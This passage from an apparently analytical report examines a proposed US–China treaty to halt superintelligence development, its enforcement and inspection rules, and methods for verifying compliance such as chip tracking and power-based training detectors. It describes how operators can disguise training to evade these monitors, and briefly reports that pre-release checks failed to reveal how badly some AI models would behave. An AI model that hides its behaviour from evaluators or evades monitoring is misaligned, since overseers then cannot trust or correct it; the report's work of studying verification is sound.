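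That is a good defence of the rules on chips, since few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI hardware and many companies already rent chips in someone else's building. It is a weaker defence of the rules on research, under which governments would watch individuals and punish them for what they taught or published. In the United States, those rules might violate the right to free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

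The November draft is milder than the earlier one in some respects. For example, it mentions monitoring researchers' employment but no longer their whereabouts. However, Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

### Who would decide

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which could add others. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body in charge of inspections and rule updates. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

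Other countries could propose amendments and attend a conference every three years, but they would have no vote. The earlier version was more like the United Nations: every country would have voted on general policy, and a council of fifteen would have made most of its decisions by majority.

Scher and colleagues changed this because they think that an agreement depends on American and Chinese participation and that neither government would trust anyone else to check on the other. The new arrangement is more realistic about power, but smaller countries would have to accept inspections and research bans that they cannot vote on. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily join as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

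Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would also give up the American lead in AI. American companies could keep running their existing models, which might stay ahead of Chinese ones for a while, but they couldn't train better models. China could find it easier to buy chips. The United States has restricted chip sales to China for years to preserve its lead, but under the draft, officials would normally approve sales of AI chips between members. The United States could still block sales of chipmaking equipment, because those would need the council's consent.

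Scher and colleagues consider this a reasonable sacrifice to stop the race, but someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner would see it as giving up the lead that safety depends on. Under the draft, that person would gain little except protection from a Chinese superintelligence, and that protection would depend on how well the treaty is enforced.

### From an inquiry to an attack

If American intelligence agencies suspected that China was hiding a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, the United States would report its concern under Article XI to China, the council and the head of the technical body. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the report and five days to give an explanation.

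If the explanation were unconvincing, the United States could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council called for one, China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. China and the United States would both have to approve the inspectors, and normally no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

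The deadlines are tight for diplomats but leave enough time for a substantial training run. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s could do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in five days, roughly as much as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. To match the largest training runs of 2025, they would need about 19 months. An inquiry might therefore come too late to stop an illegal training run. But because the limits are so low, it would probably still come in time to stop a new frontier model, unless methods had improved a great deal.

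The greater difficulty is that the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own site without breaking the agreement. Under the If Anyone Builds It version, a majority of the fifteen council members could order the inspection.

The council would then decide whether China had broken the agreement, and this decision also appears to require consensus. If it found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

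Under Article XII, however, the United States could take such action without the council's permission. It would need credible evidence that China was building superintelligence or about to start. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China also has a veto. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the United States could not use it to seize territory or change the regime. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States would have a veto there too.

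The process works much better when the suspect is a smaller country. If the United States and China both suspected a company in a third country, they could send inspectors the next day and punish a violation together. In a dispute between the two, almost every collective step would need the consent of the accused, so the agreement would depend on each country's own intelligence and its threat to act alone.

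That threat could start the war the agreement is meant to prevent. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a government with a secret superintelligence project would already have broken a more important promise, and a non-member would not have made the promise at all. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither is much of a guide to attacking a nuclear-armed country such as China, which might mistake a strike on its data centres for the start of a larger attack.

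MIRI replies that governments that understood the danger might attack each other even without an agreement, and that inspections and a process for settling disputes would give them an alternative. This is a good argument when a government is wrongly suspected, because an inspection could clear it, but it is less reassuring when the suspicion is correct and the government refuses to stop. Scher and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, would state the threat openly, but carrying it out would be just as dangerous.

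MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) goes further and argues that some powerful people will want superintelligence too much for any threat to deter them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build it. The essay compares this with wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. Such alliances show that enemies can cooperate against a common threat. But by the essay's own dates, none of its seven examples lasted more than ten years, and all had a visible human enemy. They are little evidence of whether rivals would cooperate for decades against something that nobody has built.

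### Containing holdouts

To deal with states that stay outside the agreement, the plan relies mainly on the fact that few companies can make AI chips. MIRI notes that American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the necessary memory. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the best AI hardware.

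Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to holdouts. They would also need permission to sell holdouts other advanced chips, including the processors in phones and laptops. A holdout's existing AI chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. It could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor how it used them.

MIRI's proposal would also reward countries for joining by letting them use the coalition's computers and having richer countries help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and bans on their AI services, which might otherwise undercut companies that had to follow the rules.

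Researchers could undermine this plan by moving abroad. MIRI wants the research ban to apply to members' citizens everywhere, so anyone who left to work for a holdout would risk arrest. Its plan would also fund safer work for former AI developers, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But a holdout would need to attract only a few of the best researchers. If they found a much more efficient way to train AI, the coalition's control of chips would matter less. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome its disadvantage, although that depends on how much the researchers could learn without large experiments.

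The strategy could work against most countries, but not against China, which already makes some of its own AI chips, or the United States, which designs most of the world's. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips have to join. If China or the United States refused, the other would be back in the situation the agreement was supposed to end, and export controls would only slow its rival down.

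### Leaving the agreement and ending the halt

A country could withdraw by giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

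Scher and colleagues know of no withdrawal clause as demanding as this one. A government leaving for reasons other than building superintelligence could comply to reassure its neighbours, but one that planned to build it would have no reason to surrender its chips first. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Either measure would make it harder to break out of the agreement, but it would also let one government shut down much of another's AI industry during an unrelated dispute, so countries might be less willing to sign.

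The draft is much vaguer about how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of success in alignment research, but the draft's articles contain no test for whether those conditions have been met. The agreement has no expiry date, so in practice the halt would last until the United States and China both agreed to raise the limits, and either could refuse indefinitely.

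Some supporters of Plan A consider this a serious flaw. They argue that the research ban would also slow alignment work, so the world might wait decades for a solution that the ban had made harder to find. They have also run war games of long halts, in which the agreement often broke down.

Defenders of the draft answer that the council could judge the evidence once it exists, and that anything more specific would be a guess. The council could also approve particular safety experiments that needed more compute. If it later allowed careful development, the halt would become something like Plan A.

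The draft reasonably avoids fixing a technical test decades in advance, but it could be clearer about who would judge the evidence. Under the present rules, a superpower that benefited from the freeze could extend it for reasons unrelated to safety. A country deciding whether to join would not know what conditions would end the freeze, or whether the other members would recognise when they had been met.

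### Reaching an agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe one possible path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would start by jointly declaring that neither would be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would begin tracking chips and fund research on verification.

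Next they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test inspections on each other. The full agreement would take effect only after that. In the last stages, they would solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and, eventually, build it safely.

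The dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 fits the early part of this path, but neither has committed to the rest. Many of the early steps would be useful even without a halt, which makes them easier to accept. But they would do little to slow companies, which could keep improving their models until the limits took effect. By then, the existing models might be dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues warn of this when they explain why governments shouldn't wait. A staged agreement would be safer if governments slowed development while they negotiated.

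### Other proposals

Halt advocates have proposed several simpler or more flexible treaties. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one whose main rule was a worldwide cap on training compute. Governments would have later negotiated the creation of an agency to enforce the cap. A short treaty like this would be quicker to agree on, but it would postpone the difficult questions about inspections and the use of force that take up most of MIRI's draft.

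In 2024, ControlAI published a broader plan that called for a 20-year ban on superintelligence and for rules against particular dangerous abilities, such as improving other AI systems or escaping from a controlled environment. These rules are closer to what people fear than a limit on compute is, but a developer might not discover that a model has a forbidden ability until after training it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. Countries would sign it now but would have to stop only when government AI safety institutes judged that AI was close to escaping human control. Sceptics could support this because it would require little of them if the danger never appeared. But the treaty would work only if the institutes recognised the danger in time. Anthropic's pre-release checks failed to reveal how badly some of its models would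 behave in 2026, so a treaty that relies on such tests might also miss the danger.

Another proposal is for a coalition of middle powers to act without waiting for the United States and China. The coalition would pressure both superpowers to stop, with military deterrence as a last resort, and its members would share any losses from retaliation. The Netherlands and South Korea would have considerable influence through their chip industries. But the United States could threaten or reward members one at a time until they left, and several of them depend on it for their defence. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for leaving, and accept that the plan would need governments that were deeply convinced of the danger. Even then, the coalition would be trying to impose a halt on two nuclear-armed countries that had refused one.

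## Whether compliance with a halt could be verified

Parties to a treaty that limits AI need a way to verify that the others comply. Governments enforcing a halt would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, check how known chips are being used, and check that researchers have stopped looking for more efficient methods. Inspectors in a data centre can't see chips in another building, and counting chips becomes less useful once better methods let a few do the work of thousands.

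| Task | Works in 2026 | Needs development | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, visits | Reliable detection of small sites | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Tracking new chips | Counting at factories, following shipments | Chips that prove where they are | Good, if inspectors can enter every factory |
| Checking what chips do | Inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Tamper-resistant chips, outside sensors, secure re-running of work | Good for idle chips, unproven for busy ones |
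| Checking research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Any reliable technical method | Weak |

These grades assume that governments admit inspectors, which China might not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most methods need years of research, but inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that methods relying on people need little preparation, while states could probably evade the technical ones until engineers improve them. A halt that began soon would therefore need much more intrusive inspections than one that began after years of preparation.

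### Finding the chips that already exist

Under MIRI's plan, owners would first report their chips, and officials would compare those reports with sales records from server manufacturers and from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Scher and colleagues think that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through channels that left a record. Inspectors would then visit suspicious buildings, where they could easily recognise a large data centre from its racks and cooling equipment.

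Public records already show who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for the largest sites. Of the chips it couldn't trace to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. That is only 5% of the total, but about 100,000 of them, if they were H100s working together, could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about four months.

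Satellites can help find the biggest sites. A data centre with as much computing power as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which is unusual for a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. The sample contained only four of the smaller ones, so the test is weak evidence about the best an intelligence agency could do.

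| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's target for registering such clusters | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 days | Day 1 | Distinctive cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Day 10 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 8 months | Day 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 4 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

The times are based on each chip doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, sixteen chips reach MIRI's approval level of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. The times given earlier for sixteen chips are half as long because they are based on the MIRI team's assumption of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which an H100 can manage with less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

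At MIRI's faster rate, each target date falls at about the time a cluster of that size could break the training limit. Starting with the largest clusters is sensible because a few large sites hold most of the chips. But the draft's main text gives countries 120 days to bring in every cluster above sixteen chips, while the estimate in its appendix for the smallest ones is two years. The longer estimate seems more realistic, since officials would be looking for equipment that fits in an ordinary office building.

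Verification becomes harder if a government hides chips. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for a treaty, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

#### Smuggling

American export controls have tested whether governments can track chips, and the results are discouraging. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They cite no source for this wide range, but even 100,000 would be enough for a major secret project.

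American officials have also investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys many Nvidia chips, helped Chinese customers get round the controls. Although the investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, it illustrates a weakness of sales records, which identify a chip's buyer but may not show where the chip is now or who uses it over the internet.

A treaty that included China could make smuggled chips easier to find, because the Chinese authorities could search for them too. But the authorities would also have a reason not to declare some of them, since American officials wouldn't know exactly how many to expect. Scher and colleagues propose using informants, monitoring of the repair trade and undercover sales to find smuggled chips. Undercover sales would work mainly against private smugglers, because running them inside another country would violate its sovereignty.

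### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could count them at the factory and follow them through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could shut the factory down. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, because nobody could build a factory for frontier chips without being noticed.

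Their assessment leaves out how the United States and China would check on each other, which is the hardest case. SMIC manufactures Huawei's AI chips in China, so inspectors who counted chips only at TSMC in Taiwan would miss them. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and to past production records in case someone had set chips aside before the treaty began. Tracking shipments of the special memory that AI chips need would give them a useful second count, but only until China could make enough of that memory itself.

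Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Current chips would need new software for this, which an owner could refuse to install. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the chips' security would withstand a determined government.

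Officials would also have to watch for people who use chips without owning them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate how much computing each customer buys:

operations = top speed per chip × share of top speed used × seconds of use × number of chips.

A customer who rented 1,000 H100s and ran them at half speed would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. Cloud companies would have to pool their usage figures, because a customer could otherwise split the work between several of them. The reporting proposal calls for reports twice a year, which might be enough for export controls but is far too slow for a halt, since 10,000 chips could pass the limit in about two days.

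### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can verify most easily that a chip is off, because they can cut the power to a data centre and watch it stay off without any new technology. If governments were willing to shut down most large AI data centres, they could verify much of a halt immediately. But MIRI wants people to keep using existing AI systems, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training on running chips.

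Inspectors can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and outside sensors that measure physical signs such as electricity use. They add three that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and spying. They think each could eventually give meaningful evidence by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. However, their study concerns thousands of chips running for months, so it may not apply to the clusters of seventeen or twenty chips that MIRI's draft would also cover.

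#### Limiting connections

One method that needs relatively little new technology is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a data centre answering a user's question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limits, but wouldn't need to read anyone's code.

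This would make the largest training runs impractical. It wouldn't enforce MIRI's limits on its own, because 128 H100s at half speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months and the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 18 days. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need another way to see what each group was doing.

Better methods of distributed training, which spreads the work over many sites, would weaken the limits further. Scher and Thiergart call such training a core difficulty for verification, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together train a model that none could train alone. Inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

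#### The 2026 experiments

Researchers began testing outside sensors seriously in 2026. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23 hours. He fitted a detector using only recordings of permitted activity (running a model or sitting idle), so it would flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

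This result is better than those of two earlier tests in 2026. According to Kimpson, the detectors in those tests identified undisguised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but one caught only 43% of the training under the disguise that worked best against it. Both were built using examples of training and were less reliable against disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson's detector avoids that problem because it needs no examples of cheating.

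Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the person hiding the training didn't adapt to the detector. The detector also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If inspectors accidentally leave out one kind of permitted work, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so they notice the mistake. If the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would therefore have to control how the recording was made and regularly check that the detector still recognised known examples of training, although he found that even this check can miss some corruption.

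False alarms might also overwhelm inspectors. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only to alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips, but nobody has shown how well that works. The false alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

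A meter for the whole building would be simpler. Training makes the building's power use rise and fall about once a second, because thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of training runs when nobody tried to hide them. The best disguise they tried prevented detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In small experiments, the disguise also made training take roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

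That slowdown is encouraging, because it would give inspectors more time to find a secret project and make cheating less worthwhile. But all the power readings came from a mathematical model, and nobody has tried the method in a real data centre. The method would also flag other work with a regular rhythm. Watching for longer might not catch the remaining 13%, because a disguise that works one day may work the next.

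Working out how much a chip has computed is harder than recognising training. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggest that power readings alone set only a loose limit on hidden work, but that the limit is much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the work the operator declared. Re-running it would require a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

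Another approach is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that turns all this traffic into short codes called hashes. Inspectors can't read the data from the hashes. But they can later ask the operator for a particular piece of data and confirm that it matches. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, checking *k* of them at random finds at least one false record with probability

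1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there were. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they haven't built one. Such a device would not cover undeclared sites, and inspectors would have to make sure that a declared site had no other connection to the outside world.

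#### Tamper-resistant chips

Chips that measured their own work and blocked forbidden tasks would solve many of these problems. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty hardware methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. They include mathematical proofs of how a model was trained and chips that count their own operations. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips have the new features. If development started in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034.

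Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips. In 2024 they thought a version might take less than two years to design and test. In 2026 Ansari still listed this kind of device among those without a working prototype. But Ansari argues that an imperfect device could be enough if tampering left evidence that inspectors would find, as with the seals used in nuclear inspections.

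#### Work that resembles ordinary use

Most of these methods try to separate training from use, but that distinction is becoming less helpful. Since OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, developers have got better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies, which a limit on training doesn't prevent. Some training now also consists largely of a model attempting problems and learning from its successes, so much of the computation resembles ordinary use.

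Inspectors cannot tell from a power meter whether a model is answering a customer's question or designing a better training method. To find out, they or a trusted AI system would have to examine what people ask the models to do, which would mean monitoring private conversations and commercial secrets.

### How fast better methods would erode the limits

Suppose inspectors could find every cluster above sixteen H100s. They would still have to worry about what someone could do with fewer. If better methods divide the computing needed for a given result by *g* each year, the time needed for a total saving of *S* is

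log *S* / log *g* years.

Scher and colleagues take their rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computing needed fell threefold a year. The other rates in the table are illustrative, with sixfold and sixteenfold representing faster progress and 1.2-fold a research ban that mostly works.

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Time to a 100-fold saving | Time until one chip can do the work of sixteen |
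|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 25 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1 year |

If the compute needed for training fell 100-fold, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²². Sixteen H100s could train it in two weeks instead of four years. Work that now needs a building visible to satellites would fit in a shipping container. Matching the largest training runs of 2025 without exceeding MIRI's limit would require a 500-fold reduction, which would take almost six years at a threefold reduction per year.

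Faster rates are plausible now that AI helps with the research. If efficiency gains sped up by a factor of 1.9, as gains in Anthropic's benchmark scores did, the threefold rate would become about eightfold, although benchmark scores and efficiency may not move together. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After another invention like that, reaching a 100-fold saving would take only 2.4 more years at the threefold rate.

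This is why halt advocates want to restrict research as well as chips. Without a research ban, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. A ban would have to be very effective to support a halt lasting decades. Keeping the total saving below 100-fold for thirty years would require limiting improvement to about 17% a year.

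The past rate of improvement may overstate the danger, because it comes from an industry with many researchers and plenty of chips for experiments. A small secret team would probably improve its methods more slowly, and some improvements may help only very large models. But the team could start with everything published before the ban.

### Checking that research has stopped

Research is the hardest activity to verify because much of it requires only people, ideas and small experiments. MIRI's team proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers, and having inspectors check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

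Few proposals go as far as MIRI's. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would monitor where researchers work, and MIRI staff wrote both. Another of the eight, a 2025 study of verification by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, proposes using inspectors, chip tracking, satellites, whistleblowers and interviews.

Large secret projects are vulnerable to whistleblowers. If each of 100 people independently had a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 33%. These figures are probably too high for a government project, because the government would choose loyal people and threaten anyone who talked.

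The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large workforce doesn't guarantee an early leak. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning these weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspections, so this case doesn't show that inspections would have failed.

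Automated research would make whistleblowers even less useful, because a project in which AI agents did most of the work would need fewer people, so fewer could report it. But it would also need many more chips than a few people working on paper, which would make the chip inspections more important.

### What earlier inspections found and missed

Nuclear inspectors have generally been better at checking what governments declare than at finding what they hide. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no violation, while Iraq ran a large secret programme. Inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN gave them much wider access to a defeated country. The United States and China would be unlikely to grant each other that much access.

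Inspectors did better in North Korea, where in 1992 the IAEA analysed nuclear material and found that it didn't match the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. The agency used intelligence from member states to identify suspicious sites, and demanded to see them. North Korea refused, and it eventually built nuclear weapons even though inspectors had detected the violation.

The record on chemical weapons is similar. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors found gaps in its declaration, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. The convention also allows challenge inspections, which MIRI copied in its draft. No country asked for one in the convention's first 25 years,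 so there is little evidence of how they would work in a serious dispute.

Only a few companies make advanced chips, and they keep sales records, which would help inspectors verify a halt. But a chip that has been used to train a forbidden model looks the same as any other, whereas plutonium production leaves physical traces that chemists can find years later. A thief can also copy a finished model onto a few small drives. Inspectors would therefore have to catch most violations as they happened, so inspections that succeed only slowly would be less valuable than they were for nuclear weapons.

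### Tests that would settle the question

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to comply or cheat. If inspections would catch 60% of violations and they find nothing, the government's confidence that its rival is complying rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%, the level required in an earlier example of an assurance game. If the government starts out 80% sure that its rival is cheating, inspections would have to catch about 90% of violations to reach the same level. In both cases, inspections would have to catch violations before the rival could finish building a dangerous system.

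Nobody knows whether a real inspection system would reach those levels, but governments could find out by running several trials:

- **A search for hidden chips.** A cooperating country could conceal clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips, while an outside team with the powers that a treaty would provide tried to find them. The result would be the share found at each size and how long it took.
- **A full count.** Chipmakers, memory companies and data centre owners could compare their records. If the unexplained gap stayed near a million chips, a halt would begin with room for a very large secret project. If it shrank to a few thousand, smuggling and old stockpiles would matter much less.
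- **A contest in a working data centre.** Inspectors could monitor thousands of chips for several months while a well-paid team tried to train a model without being caught. The team should know how the sensors work and be free to adapt. It should also try training that resembles ordinary use, which the 2026 experiments hardly tested.
- **A joint American and Chinese pilot.** Each government could install its sensors on a small number of the other's older chips. This would show whether their engineers could agree that the equipment worked and didn't steal secrets.
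- **A measurement of progress without large experiments.** Researchers could work for a year with only sixteen H100s and the methods already published. If they cut the computing needed for a given result by much more than 17%, inspectors could not rely on limits on chips for a halt lasting decades unless they could also detect small research teams.

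## Whether Chinese leaders see the risk and would accept a halt

China would have to take part in some of these trials and in any treaty that could stop the race. Halt advocates give different reasons for thinking its leaders could be brought to agree, and the evidence supports some better than others.

### What halt advocates assume

People who expect China to join rely on one or more of these assumptions:

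- Chinese leaders already fear losing control of advanced AI.
- They would fear it if they saw the evidence.
- Leaders who shared that fear would join a treaty and keep to it.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was "sufficiently concerned" about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They count on persuasion, because they believe that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will. But they don't expect fear to make the two countries trust each other. Without inspections, they think, each would assume the other was hiding chips.

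Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on fear, and expect any government that understands the danger to stay in a treaty. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they admit that leaders may never believe in the danger. For a leader who doesn't, they propose an alliance of great powers that would make racing too dangerous. Their example includes China, however. If China were the country that disagreed, the others would have to coerce a nuclear power that makes some of its own AI chips.

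Max Tegmark of FLI expects the Chinese Communist Party to stop domestic companies from building superintelligence in order to protect its own power. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants sanctions and export controls in case governments refuse a halt. Katzke and Futerman assume that Chinese leaders understand how much power superintelligence would give the United States. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* takes no position on China.

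These fears could lead to different policies. A leader who feared that a Chinese company would become too powerful could put it under state control and continue development. One who feared American domination would want the United States to stop, but might be glad to continue China's own work in secret. Only a leader who feared that any superintelligence would escape control, including a Chinese one, would have a strong reason to obey a worldwide ban even if violations would go undetected.

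Suppose, for illustration, a 20% chance that China's leaders already fear superintelligence, a 50% chance that evidence would persuade them if they don't, and a 40% chance that they would join a treaty if they did. The chance of China joining is then (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) × 0.4, or 24%. Proof that the leaders were already afraid would raise it only to 40%.

### What Chinese leaders have said

Most of the public record consists of official summaries, which party officials word carefully for several audiences. The most important one describes the 25 April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, which was its first on AI since 2018. In *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Xi warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for systems to monitor the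 technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He also speaks of winning "superiority" in AI and mastering high-end chips. One of the six paragraphs about his speech concerns risk.

The summary uses "controllable" in two senses. Xi wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable, a phrase Chinese leaders had already used in 2018. He also wanted chips and software that were "autonomously controllable". DigiChina, a Stanford University project, asked eight specialists to interpret the session. The editor of its *Forum* explains that "autonomously controllable" means free of foreign interference, and that the Chinese word for "safe" can also mean "secure". So "safe and controllable AI" in a Chinese document doesn't necessarily refer to the risk of machines escaping human control.

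Three months earlier, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), the official summary published by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, says he compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe pressing the accelerator without a working brake. The point of the brake is to let the driver go faster, so the comparison expresses less concern than it may seem to. He said that disorderly competition between countries would be a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore, and that China would not engage in "excessive international competition". He wanted the UN to play the central role in setting rules, as it had in nuclear safety and biosecurity. He was also confident that China's own regulations could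 manage AI soundly, which is hard to reconcile with believing that nobody knows how to control it.

Xi raised AI risk directly with Trump in 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'* reports that at the White House on 24 September he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and that their competition should be a race to catch up with one another rather than a wrestling match. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November he again called for keeping AI under human control, and for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks".

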